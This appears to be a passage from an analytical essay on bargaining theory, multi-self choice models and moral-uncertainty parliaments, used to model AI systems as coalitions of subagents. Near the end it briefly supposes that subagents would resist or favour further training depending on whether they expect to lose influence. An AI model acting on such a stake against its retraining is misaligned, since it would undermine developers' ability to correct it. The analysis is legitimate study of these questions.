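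Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any rule that always picks from the Pareto frontier and satisfies his linearity condition must maximise a sum of utilities with fixed weights. The linearity condition requires that a choice made before the uncertainty resolves give the average of the choices that would be made afterwards. This gives a different argument for Harsanyi's weighted sum, but it too does not determine the weights.

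Myerson's concavity condition is less strict. Early agreement can help, as it did in the coin example, but no subagent may expect less from agreeing early than from waiting. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose heads lets the subagents share one unit of utility in any proportion, while tails allows only one plan, worth 1 to A and 0.2 to B. If they wait, they split the unit equally on heads, so A's expected utility is 0.75 and B's is 0.35. If they agree before the toss, Nash's rule gives B 0.9 of the unit on heads, so each has an expected utility of 0.55. This violates the condition because A expects less from agreeing early, although B expects more.

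Myerson showed that a bargaining rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian if it meets the concavity condition, picks from the frontier and satisfies Nash's independence condition. A utilitarian rule maximises a sum of utilities, an egalitarian rule equalises gains, and both require a common scale.

Weaker conditions allow other rules. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* replaces Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity, keeps his other three conditions, and arrives at the scaled-sum rule. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) derives a family of rules for parties who know their options but not their fallback. The family includes both Nash's rule and the equal-gains rule.

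In the coin examples, A and B agree about the odds. If they disagreed, a deal could also make their weights change as evidence came in.

### Bargaining by the minute

In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) took the number of stages to infinity. Their agenda is a set of options that grows continuously over time, as when a company's profits accumulate and its owners keep agreeing on how to share them. The solution is a path of agreements, one for each moment. Each agreement covers all the options so far and serves as the fallback for the next.

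Suppose the hour of computing time becomes available gradually. When a fraction t of it is available, the frontier is uA² + uB = t. If A and B bargain once, at the end, Nash's rule gives A 20 minutes. If they bargain each time another half-hour becomes available, A gets 23.6 minutes, and if they bargain over every five minutes, A gets 28.3 minutes. As the stages get shorter, A's share approaches 30 minutes.

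In the limit, the frontier's slope at each moment determines how fast each subagent gains. If f(uA, uB) is the time at which a pair of utilities first becomes available, the solution for two parties is

duA/dt = 1 / (2 × ∂f/∂uA) and duB/dt = 1 / (2 × ∂f/∂uB).

In the example, f is uA² + uB, so A's utility grows at a rate of 1/(4uA) and B's at a rate of 1/2. Both uA² and uB therefore equal t/2, and the subagents share each new second equally. A does worse in a single bargain because its first few minutes bring most of its benefit, so it has less to gain by holding out for more. Over a very short time, A's utility is close to a straight line, so this disadvantage disappears.

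The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leads to the same limit, because it agrees with Nash's rule on any straight frontier and a small enough step makes a smooth frontier nearly straight. The path also stays the same under any relabelling of utilities that preserves their order, even one that changes how much better one outcome is than another. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no rule for a single bargain between two parties can be efficient, symmetric and unaffected by such relabelling. With small enough steps, an observer could therefore predict the outcome without knowing which of the two rules the subagents follow or how to scale their utilities.

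The observer would still need to know the agenda. Suppose the owner of the computer offers the whole hour from the start, but with only a small chance of delivering it, and this chance rises gradually to certainty. At every stage, Nash's rule gives A 20 minutes of the promised hour and B 40, however small the steps are. The subagents and the final options are the same as when the hour arrived bit by bit, but A ends up with 20 minutes instead of 30. The weight on A is 0.536 when A gets 20 minutes and 0.586 when it gets 30.

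O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given. Their time-consistency axiom requires only that if the parties restart from any agreement on the path, they follow the rest of the same path. They call Kalai's condition much stronger because it requires the parties to reach the same final agreement whatever smaller set they begin with.

### Foresight and renegotiation

An observer can rule out history dependence from this source if the subagents either follow a rule that passes Kalai's test or bargain once over every option they will ever have, before anything else binds them. Philosophers who model moral uncertainty later faced a similar choice between one large bargain and many small ones.

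Foresight can turn a staged negotiation into a single bargain. Suppose A and B know that the hour is coming and that they lose nothing by waiting. If they sign nothing now, A will get 20 minutes. Each will refuse any early agreement that raises the other's final share, because it would lower their own. They could still sign an agreement that does not change the final division. Under Nash's rule, the gains from that agreement must be in the same ratio as the final gains, about 1 to 1.155. A lottery between the first pair of early plans that gives them (0.155, 0.179) would meet this condition.

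This no longer works if the hour might never arrive. Without the hour, A and B would have only the early plans to bargain over, and only gains in the ratio of 1 to 4 would leave that result unchanged. No interim agreement has both this ratio and the earlier one, so under Nash's rule every interim agreement changes the result with the hour, the result without it, or both. Rachmilevitch points out that parties may then refuse a contract that would have protected them all if talks broke down. A should refuse the coin toss if it thinks the hour has more than about a 51% chance of arriving, assuming that A gets nothing if it refuses and the hour never arrives. Under the equal-gains rule, the subagents could safely sign any agreement that gives them the same amount, up to 0.16 each.

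They might instead sign a separate agreement for each set of options that could arise. Rachmilevitch warns that such contracts can be complicated and costly, and that they offer no protection if talks collapse before the parties learn which options they have.

The order of negotiations can also affect the total surplus to be shared. Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations*, study a principal who negotiates separately with two agents, where each deal also affects the agent who isn't part of it. The total surplus is highest when the principal negotiates with the stronger agent first, whether the deals help or hurt the agent left out.

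Reopening an early agreement doesn't by itself undo its influence. The bargain over the hour was already a renegotiation, and the coin toss stayed in force until both subagents accepted something better. Once they reach (0.482, 0.768), they are on the frontier, so any change that helps A will hurt B. A could get its 20 minutes back only if the first agreement weren't binding and A could cancel it alone.

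Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, gives a more hopeful result for parties who can all negotiate from the start. In his model, if anyone stays out of the talks, the parties renegotiate in the next round under the existing contract. When the risk that talks end for good is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately and agrees on Nash's solution. This result doesn't cover a case like the hour, where important options appear only after the subagents have agreed.

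Parties have practical reasons both to keep settled issues closed and to leave them open. *The Game of Negotiations* raises the worry that a dispute over a few issues could hold up agreement on many others. But parties may get past a difficult issue faster if they can still offer concessions on an earlier one. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* notes that parties generally have a reason to reopen a first contract after a second one, but deadlines and legal costs often stop them.

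Subagents have no courts to enforce their agreements, so early agreements last only if the system can keep its commitments. Consolidation by contract requires the same ability, so a system that can consolidate this way can also have its goal shaped by an early contract.

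## 2004 to 2015: Inconsistent choice described as a group of selves

Bargaining theorists start with the parties' goals and work out what they will agree on. Someone studying a trained system usually has to work backwards, inferring any subagents from the system's visible choices. Decision theorists have studied this reverse problem in people. They treated a person as a group of "selves", each a subagent with consistent preferences. They asked which patterns of choice such a group could produce and how much an observer could learn about the selves from those choices.

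### Preferences that every self must share

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) credits Robert Aumann with the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, published in 1962. Aumann thought that none of the expected-utility axioms described people accurately, but completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Theorists now use the name "Aumann utility" for a function that gives one option a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers it. The function's ranking is a completion of the agent's preferences, because it also ranks the pairs of options that those preferences leave unranked.

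Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gaps by using a set of utility functions. They assumed that preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. There is then a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

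where E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. If each function belongs to a self with a veto, this is the committee that Wentworth later described, with lotteries added.

The proof uses independence to show that only the difference between two lotteries matters, so if moving 10% of the probability from one outcome to another is an improvement, it is an improvement whichever lottery the agent starts with. Any two improvements also add up to an improvement. On a graph, the improvements form a convex cone, a region that widens from a point in straight lines. A closed convex cone is the region where a set of linear inequalities all hold, and each inequality corresponds to one utility function.

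The theorem covers any system with a finite list of outcomes. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) extended it to countably infinite lists, where each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, and showed that it fails for larger sets.

Suppose the traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most has a cautious self and a bold self, who disagree about how good Bangkok is.

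| Option | Cautious self | Bold self |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both selves would rather go to Bangkok if a gamble offers less than a 40% chance of Cardiff, and both would rather gamble if it offers more than 75%. Between those odds the traveller has no preference. The coin toss, with its 50% chance of Cardiff, falls in this range. Raising the chance to 55% would improve the gamble, but the traveller would still have no preference between it and Bangkok.

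To complete the ranking, the traveller has to give the two selves weights. With weight w on the cautious self, Bangkok is worth 0.75w + 0.4(1 − w), or 0.4 + 0.35w. The coin toss is worth 0.5 whatever the weight, so Bangkok ranks higher when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Choosing a weight means choosing the odds, between 40% and 75%, at which a gamble is as good as Bangkok. By Harsanyi's theorem, a completion that maximises expected utility must be a weighted sum of this kind. Both weights must also be above zero. At odds of exactly 75%, the cautious self is indifferent and the bold self prefers the gamble, so the traveller prefers it too. Putting all the weight on the cautious self would make the traveller indifferent instead.

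The traveller's existing preferences don't determine w. Contracts might settle it, and theorists later argued over whether an agent that leaves w undetermined can be exploited.

An agent can also fill the gaps in its preferences without settling on one weight, if it gives up independence. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, describes a rule that scores each option by whichever weight in a fixed range is least favourable to it. Suppose the scheduler applies this rule with weights on output from 0.25 to 0.75. The fast and thrifty plans each score 0.25, so the scheduler is indifferent between them, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally ranked plans to rank equally with each of them. The scheduler would have a complete ranking, but it would not be maximising the expected value of any utility function.

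Danan also proves that completeness and independence are harder to achieve together when the subagents' own preferences may contain gaps. No general method of combining such preferences can guarantee both properties if it also meets three modest conditions: it respects unanimous indifference, compares two options using only the subagents' utilities for those two, and is not indifferent between all options.

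### How many selves are there?

An observer could recover the values 0.75 and 0.4 from the traveller's choices, but not the number of selves. Adding a third self that valued Bangkok at 0.6 would not affect the choices, because it would object to a change only if the cautious or the bold self did too. In general, the preferences determine the set of utility functions except for their scales and whether the set includes functions that are weighted sums of the others.

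Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017) shows that every function in the set can be an Aumann utility. For the traveller, such a set could contain a function for each value of Bangkok strictly between 0.4 and 0.75. Each of these functions is a completion, and the traveller prefers one option to another when they all rank it higher. The same choices could therefore come from two selves with vetoes or from one person who hasn't settled on a completion. Leonetti mentions a similar interpretation, in which people are unsure of their own future tastes.

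In some cases no finite group of selves can represent an agent's preferences. In an example adapted from McCarthy and colleagues, an option is a place on a map and a sum of money, and a lottery is treated as its average place and average sum. One option is at least as good as another if it brings at least one extra dollar for each kilometre between the two places. Representing these preferences requires a self for each of the infinitely many compass directions, each valuing a dollar as much as a kilometre in its own direction. As Wentworth argued, a finite group is enough for a finite set of options, but it may not be once the options include lotteries.

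### Settling exchange rates in pairs

Two selves can complete their joint preferences by agreeing on one relative weight. Baucells and Shapley (2008) showed in *Multiperson utility* that nine such pairwise agreements can be enough for ten selves, even though ten selves form 45 pairs.

They assume that individuals have complete preferences and that coalitions can have preferences too. Under their Extended Pareto Rule, if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer x to y, the combined coalition must also prefer x. A pair with complete preferences in effect has an exchange rate between its members' utilities.

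Suppose subagents A and B agree that one unit of A's utility counts as much as two of B's, and B and C agree that one unit of B's counts as much as three of C's. One unit of A's utility must then count as much as six of C's, so the group's weights on A, B and C are in the ratio 6:3:1.

If A and C had instead agreed on 1:4, the rates would allow a kind of arbitrage. Moving two units from B would give A one unit, and A and B would be indifferent. Taking six units from C would then restore B's two, and B and C would be indifferent. At 1:4, A could restore C's six units by giving up 1.5 of its own. Each exchange leaves the third subagent unaffected, so the whole group should be indifferent too. But A ends up half a unit worse off, and nobody has gained. The Extended Pareto Rule excludes such rates, and Baucells and Shapley call this a "no arbitrage" condition.

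When every individual and every pair has complete preferences, and the options vary enough for the rates to matter, coalitions of every size have complete preferences too. Each coalition's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem leaves these weights open, but for n subagents they follow from the rates agreed by n − 1 pairs, as long as those pairs link all the subagents without forming a loop.

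In *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002) found that when options have several attributes, pairs of group members can, under some conditions, determine the group's utility function by agreeing on only one attribute.

Baucells and Shapley's result doesn't depend on the order in which pairs settle, because it assumes their rates are already consistent with one another. But rates from separate bargains may not be consistent, since each pair has its own frontier and disagreement point. Suppose that, bargaining separately, A and B would settle on 1:2, B and C on 1:3, and A and C on 1:4. Once any two pairs have made binding agreements, the last pair has to accept the rate those agreements imply.

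| Pairs that settle first | Rate left for the last pair | Weights on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A–C at 1:6 | 6:3:1 |
| A–B and A–C | B–C at 1:2 | 4:2:1 |
| B–C and A–C | A–B at 1:1.33 | 4:3:1 |

A plan that takes 0.6 units from A and gives B one unit would lower the weighted sum in the first two rows and raise it in the last, so the group would accept the plan only if A and B were the last to settle. In each case the group has a single utility function, but the order of the agreements determines which one.

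### Cycles from voting

A unanimity rule cannot produce circular preferences. If every self finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then every self finds X at least as good as Z. An observer who sees a real cycle can therefore rule out a committee of consistent selves that each hold a veto.

Majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did for the three subagents whose votes put A above B, B above C, and C above A. If such selves vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on the order, because the option left out of the first vote wins. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

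A theorem by Leonetti covers such cases. It assumes independence and that every lottery is at least as good as itself, but it doesn't require transitivity or continuity. Preferences with these properties behave as if there were a list of committees of selves, with one lottery at least as good as another when at least one member of every committee thinks so. If each committee has one member, the rule is unanimity. If there are three selves and the list contains every possible pair, the rule is a majority vote, because every pair includes a supporter only when at least two of the three selves are in favour.

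A group of voting selves can thus satisfy independence and still have cyclic preferences. If the selves instead added up their utilities with fixed weights, each option would have a single score and the group's preferences could not be cyclic. But they would need a way to choose the weights, and voting on each pair of options doesn't provide one.

### Two selves looking for a compromise

People's choices between two options can also depend on what else is available. Suppose apartments A and B cost the same, but A is near better schools and B is closer to work. In a typical experiment, about half the subjects choose each. Experimenters then add apartment C. If C is worse than B on both counts but closer to work than A, most people choose B. If C is even closer to work than B but has worse schools, most people again choose B, which is now the middle option. Psychologists call the first result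 the attraction effect and the second the compromise effect.

Neither effect fits a committee that uses only unanimity or majority votes between pairs of options, because adding C doesn't change how any self compares A with B. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) explains both effects as the result of bargaining between two selves. Each self gives an option one point for every available option that it ranks lower. The pair then chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

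In the table, each cell gives the score for distance to work, followed by the score for schools.

| Available apartments | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | – | A or B |
| A, B and a C that is worse than B on both counts | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | B |
| A, B and a C with the shortest commute and worst schools | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | B |

Adding the scores would produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, because the scores of all three apartments in the last row total 2.

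The same rule can be described more naturally as a negotiation. Each self begins by accepting only its favourite option. If the favourites differ, both selves also accept their second choices, then their third, until some option is acceptable to both. The rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't need a common scale for utility.

De Clippel and Eliaz also describe a game that leads to the same result. The selves take turns proposing an option, and a rejected option is no longer available. Suppose the commuting self starts by proposing C in the last case. If the schools self rejects C, it must then propose A or B, and the commuting self can get B either way, by rejecting A or accepting B. Knowing this, the schools self rejects C, which has the worst schools, and the outcome is B.

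De Clippel and Eliaz prove that only their rule meets five conditions and some basic requirements, such as treating the two selves equally. Two of the five conditions are generalised forms of the attraction and compromise effects. The theorem therefore shows that bargaining between two selves could account for these effects, but it doesn't derive them from independent assumptions about how selves bargain.

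Their model can still fail a test when an observer sees only choices, not the selves' rankings. Suppose someone is torn between every pair of four options, a, b, c and d, and chooses b from a, b and c, but d from every set of three that includes d. Under the model, the option chosen from any three must lie between the other two in both selves' rankings. The first choice therefore places b between a and c. The others place d between a and b and also between b and c, which is impossible if b is between a and c, so no pair of selves following the model could make these choices.

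When choices do fit the model, an observer can recover the selves' rankings of the options that matter, but can't tell which self is which. Suppose both selves prefer a and b to c and d, but disagree within each pair. The observer can't tell whether the self that prefers a to b also prefers c to d. This makes no difference to the outcome, because the selves would choose c or d only if a and b were both unavailable, and they would then disagree about c and d either way.

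### With enough selves, anything fits

De Clippel and Eliaz's model is testable because it fixes both the bargaining rule and the number of selves. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences, a multi-self model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves.

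Ambrus and Rozen argue that the number of selves needed to explain a pattern of choice grows in proportion to the number of "mistakes" in it. A chooser makes a mistake by picking an option from a large menu but not from a smaller menu that still contains it. For example, someone makes a mistake if they pick B from all three apartments but pick A when only A and B are available. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that five selves per mistake are almost always enough, under an extra assumption called scale-invariance. A researcher could therefore use 50 selves to explain almost any pattern with up to ten mistakes.

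A looser model, in which a different self can control each decision, explains even more with fewer selves. Ten selves are enough to fit any pattern of choices among ten options, because the researcher can give each option a self that ranks it first and assume that this self was in control whenever the chooser picked that option. But the model doesn't predict which self will be in control next time.

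A claim that an AI system behaves like a coalition of subagents has the same weakness if it doesn't specify the number of subagents. Finding a coalition that fits the system's past choices is then little evidence that the coalition exists. The number also affects predictions about how the system will consolidate. In the example of the hour of computing time, counting A as two subagents raised its share under Nash's rule from 20 minutes to 30. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves. For an AI system, that information would probably have to come from its internal workings as well as its choices.

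People can also provide information by reporting that they are torn. But developers often teach language models what people prefer by using forced choices between pairs of outputs. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities that can conflict. A person may feel strongly torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, but not care at all whether they save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they must pick an option in each case, their answers can look equally arbitrary, and standard models treat the inconsistency as noise.

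In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forced answers could make a learning algorithm much less accurate by some measures, but only slightly less accurate by others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the algorithm learned their preferences from considerably fewer questions. Reporting indecision helped even if the reports didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

Some priorities remain hidden even from an observer who knows they might exist. For example, a person may want an automated rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Whether a single decision serves that priority depends on what the rule does in all the other cases, so comparing options one case at a time may not reveal it.

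## 2009 to 2025: What happens if the parts of one mind fail to agree

When a buyer and a seller can't agree on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the car. Two subagents in one system can't walk away like this, because the system will do something in the next second whether or not they agree. What it does depends on its design. Anyone who models the system's behaviour as a bargain therefore has to specify the disagreement point. In the example of the hour of computing time, changing the disagreement point cut A's share from 20 minutes to 2.

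Philosophers met the same problem when studying moral uncertainty, in which someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. In their models, each moral theory has a representative inside the person's head, and these representatives bargain with each other.

### A parliament of theories

Someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong has some credence, or degree of belief, in each view. The most popular proposal for how she should decide is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. She scores each option by how strongly each view favours it, multiplies each score by her credence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with credences as weights, and it also needs a common scale for the scores.

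Following the theory with the highest credence needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake, and the answer can depend on how the person counts theories. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes someone with 60% credence in a theory that permits eating meat and 40% in one that forbids it, so she eats meat. She then notices that the first theory has two versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids meat now has the highest credence, so she stops eating it.

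In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves points out that this leaves both the bargaining and voting procedures unspecified.

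Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced voting with the version of Nash's rule that allows for unequal power, and used each theory's credence as its share of the power. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, and its credence between them, doesn't change the outcome, so the model avoids the earlier problem in which counting A as two subagents raised its share of the hour. The model does require an observer to measure each subagent's power directly. A person's credences provide that measure, but a trained system may contain nothing equivalent.

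### Drawing lots

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the model give good advice, and list several candidates without settling on one.

If the theories fail to agree, one candidate outcome gives each theory the worst result it could get from any available option. This lets an option that no theory favors affect the choice. In one example, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do.

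| Grant | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the worst results are 10 for the first theory and 0 for the second. With equal credences, Nash's rule picks disease eradication, where the product of the gains is 5 × 9 = 45, compared with 0 for each of the other options. Adding the rat experiments lowers the first theory's worst result to −50. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so the rule picks cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take cases like this as a reason to look for the worst results only among options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the rat experiments.

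In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves chooses the random-dictator point. If the theories can't agree, a lottery picks one to determine the decision alone, and each theory's chance equals the person's credence in it.

Suppose someone has 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than refraining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the random dictator, the person eats meat with 90% probability. Any change to that probability would help one theory and hurt the other, so there is nothing to bargain over, and Nash's rule gives the same 90% lottery. This result stays the same however serious the wrong might be. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, if eating meat is one point better on the first theory, the person should refrain whenever it is more than nine points worse on the second.

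Under Nash's rule, the person strictly prefers a 90% chance of eating meat to either eating it for certain or refraining for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this violates independence. The scheduler violated it in the same way when it scored a coin toss above both the fast and the thrifty plans. No fixed weights could reproduce these choices, so a system that held a new bargain for every decision would not be acting on a single utility function.

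With more options, A and B can both do better than the random-dictator point. Suppose each has an even chance of controlling the whole hour. Each then has an expected utility of 0.5, and Nash's rule maximises (uA − 0.5) × (0.5 − uA²). The product is highest when 3uA² − uA − 0.5 = 0, which gives A a utility of 0.608 and B 0.631. A gets 22 minutes and a weight of 0.549, close to the 20 minutes and 0.536 that A gets when neither receives anything without a deal.

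When the odds are uneven, Greaves's version counts credence twice, once in the lottery and again as bargaining power. If A had 90% of the bargaining power and a fallback of zero, it would get 49 minutes. If it also had a 90% chance of being dictator, it would get 53 minutes.

The random-dictator point isn't always well defined. If A has two favourite outcomes and B cares which one A picks, B's expected utility from the lottery depends on how A breaks the tie. Nash's rule can't choose between outcomes when one party is indifferent between all of them, because that party's gain is always zero, which makes the product of the gains zero for every outcome.

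### What the fallback could be in an AI system

Inaction is the easiest fallback to build. A program might time out, return an error or decline the task when its components conflict. But inaction can favour one side. If the data-centre scheduler ran nothing during a deadlock, it would finish no jobs and use no electricity. On the scales used earlier, an idle night would give the output subagent a utility of −2 and the electricity subagent 2.5, compared with the 1 it gets from the thrifty plan, so the electricity subagent would veto every plan.

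With a status quo fallback, the system keeps doing what it was already doing, like the scheduler with its default plan. In a trained network, this might be its behaviour before a new round of training. This fallback depends on history more than the other candidates do, because any earlier agreement or accident can become the new status quo.

Random dictatorship has a rough counterpart in language models, which usually choose each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. If two conflicting tendencies made two answers likely, sampling would sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. An operator can also set a model to take the most probable word every time, which is closer to letting the strongest subagent win and would leave the weaker one with little to bargain with. Both resemblances are only in behaviour, and they don't show that the model contains parties that could agree on something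 better.

The fallback can outweigh even a very large difference in power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when a theory with a tiny credence gets its favourite option. Suppose theory 1 has 99% of the credence, theory 2 has 1%, and there are only two options, one favoured by each. Suppose also that a breakdown would be no worse for theory 2 than theory 1's favourite. Nash's rule then picks theory 2's favourite outright if theory 1 would lose more than 99 times as much by going from that option to a breakdown as by going from its own favourite to that option. This can't happen when the fallback is a random dictator, which would choose theory 2's favourite only 1% of the time.

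Philosophers have the opposite worry about maximising expected choiceworthiness. They call it fanatical because a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice if it assigns high enough stakes. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, a woman is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Nash's rule is less vulnerable to this because multiplying a theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change the outcome, though how vulnerable it is depends on the disagreement point.

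### One large bargain or many small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most important objection to their own model is about how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. For example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The donation matters much more than the killing under the utilitarian theory, and the reverse is true under the common-sense theory.

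| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, each bargain has two options and no compromise, so Jenny tosses a fair coin for each. The four combinations are equally likely, and each theory's expected value is zero. If they bargain over both decisions at once, each can concede the decision where it has less at stake. Jenny lets two die and funds the extinction work, which gives each theory a value of 9.

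In the work on staged bargaining, the order of agreements changed the result because each deal became the fallback for the next. In Jenny's case, neither decision affects the fallback for the other. The result changes only because bargaining over each issue separately prevents the theories from conceding on one in return for a gain on the other.

Fixed weights avoid the problem if the two issues are separable under both theories. If Jenny adds the two columns with equal weights, she lets two die because that choice is 19 points better under one theory and only 1 point worse under the other, and she funds the extinction work for the same reason. She reaches the same answer whether she takes the decisions together or one at a time. Any weights with a ratio between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 would also give this answer, but they must stay the same across decisions. If she rescaled each theory's scores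 to run from 0 to 1 separately for each decision, both decisions would be ties.

This is an argument for consolidation among subagents. Two subagents that now settle each decision separately could both gain by agreeing on weights once and applying them to every decision. But they would have to predict roughly which decisions were coming, and the weights they chose would depend on that prediction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the correct bargain in principle covers everything the person will ever decide. Since nobody can carry that out, a usable theory should give about the same answer for smaller bargains, and Nash's rule doesn't.

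Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how Nash's rule treats gambles. James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause, and both theories value each extra dollar as much as the last. The rule lets him divide his budget in proportion to his credences, which many donors find natural. But it equally allows him to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin.

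In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They kept that verdict in the abstract of the 2023 working paper, but in the 2024 journal version they called it an open question which of the two is better.

### Dividing the resources instead

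Plant is more enthusiastic about internal bargaining. He gives each theory's representative a share of the person's money and time, equal to her credence in that theory, to spend as it likes. If the representatives can't agree on anything better, each spends its own share.

Plant tests the idea on a diner with 40% credence in a theory that condemns eating meat and 60% in one that permits it, with a subagent representing each theory. Ordering 40% of a salad and 60% of a steak would be a poor compromise, because the first theory condemns it almost as strongly as a whole steak. A lottery also ignores the stakes. The stronger subagent could impose its choice, but the weaker one might then refuse to share its resources when the stronger one wanted them later. Plant prefers a trade over time, in which the diner gives up the meat and the second subagent gets something in return, such as more charity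 work. He concedes that such stories are easy to adjust, and that there is no clear fact about what the disagreement point would be.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, turn the idea into a more exact theory, which they model on a market with property rights. In one case, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If each representative spends its half of her savings, one half pays for fertility treatment, the other pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories see some good in malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options as

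u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m and u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m,

where f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The disagreement point is f = c = 0.5, which gives both theories zero. Spending everything on malaria nets gives both of them 3, and this is Nash's solution.

Some decisions involve nothing to divide, so each representative receives a lottery ticket instead. If they fail to agree, a draw picks one of them to decide alone, as a random dictator. In the main example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone can block either shaft, or leave both alone and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On a theory that values all the animals equally, saving the giraffes is worth 10, saving the canaries 20 and blocking neither shaft 18. If a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe, the values are 10, 5 and 9. With equal credence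 in the two theories, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on the first and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft has a higher value than the lottery on both theories, so the representatives agree to it.

No such compromise exists for someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. The lottery then gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version in which the representatives still bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes the most probable option, which here means not pushing him. An observer could easily mistake an AI system that used this second version for one with a single goal, because its choices would show no randomness even though each still depended on a new bargain.

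Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the objection about small bargains by restricting the options to plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should treat them as one bargain. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the bargain needn't cover that. This reply is reasonable for people, whose ability to plan changes slowly. In an AI system, though, the compromise would depend on how far ahead the system can plan, so an upgrade that let it consider more decisions at once could change the compromise between the same subagents.

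Plant raises a further difficulty about learning. Suppose a philanthropist has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and expects that studying more philosophy would leave her evenly split. The first theory's representative would oppose the study because it would lose resources, and the second's would support it, although neither doubts its own theory. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, but leaves the question open. Subagents whose influence depended on further training would similarly support or oppose that training according to whether they expected to gain or lose influence.

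Equal shares give A and B half an hour each. Neither can give up any time without losing utility, so they have no trade to make.

| What happens without a deal | Disagreement point | A's utility | B's utility | A's minutes | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
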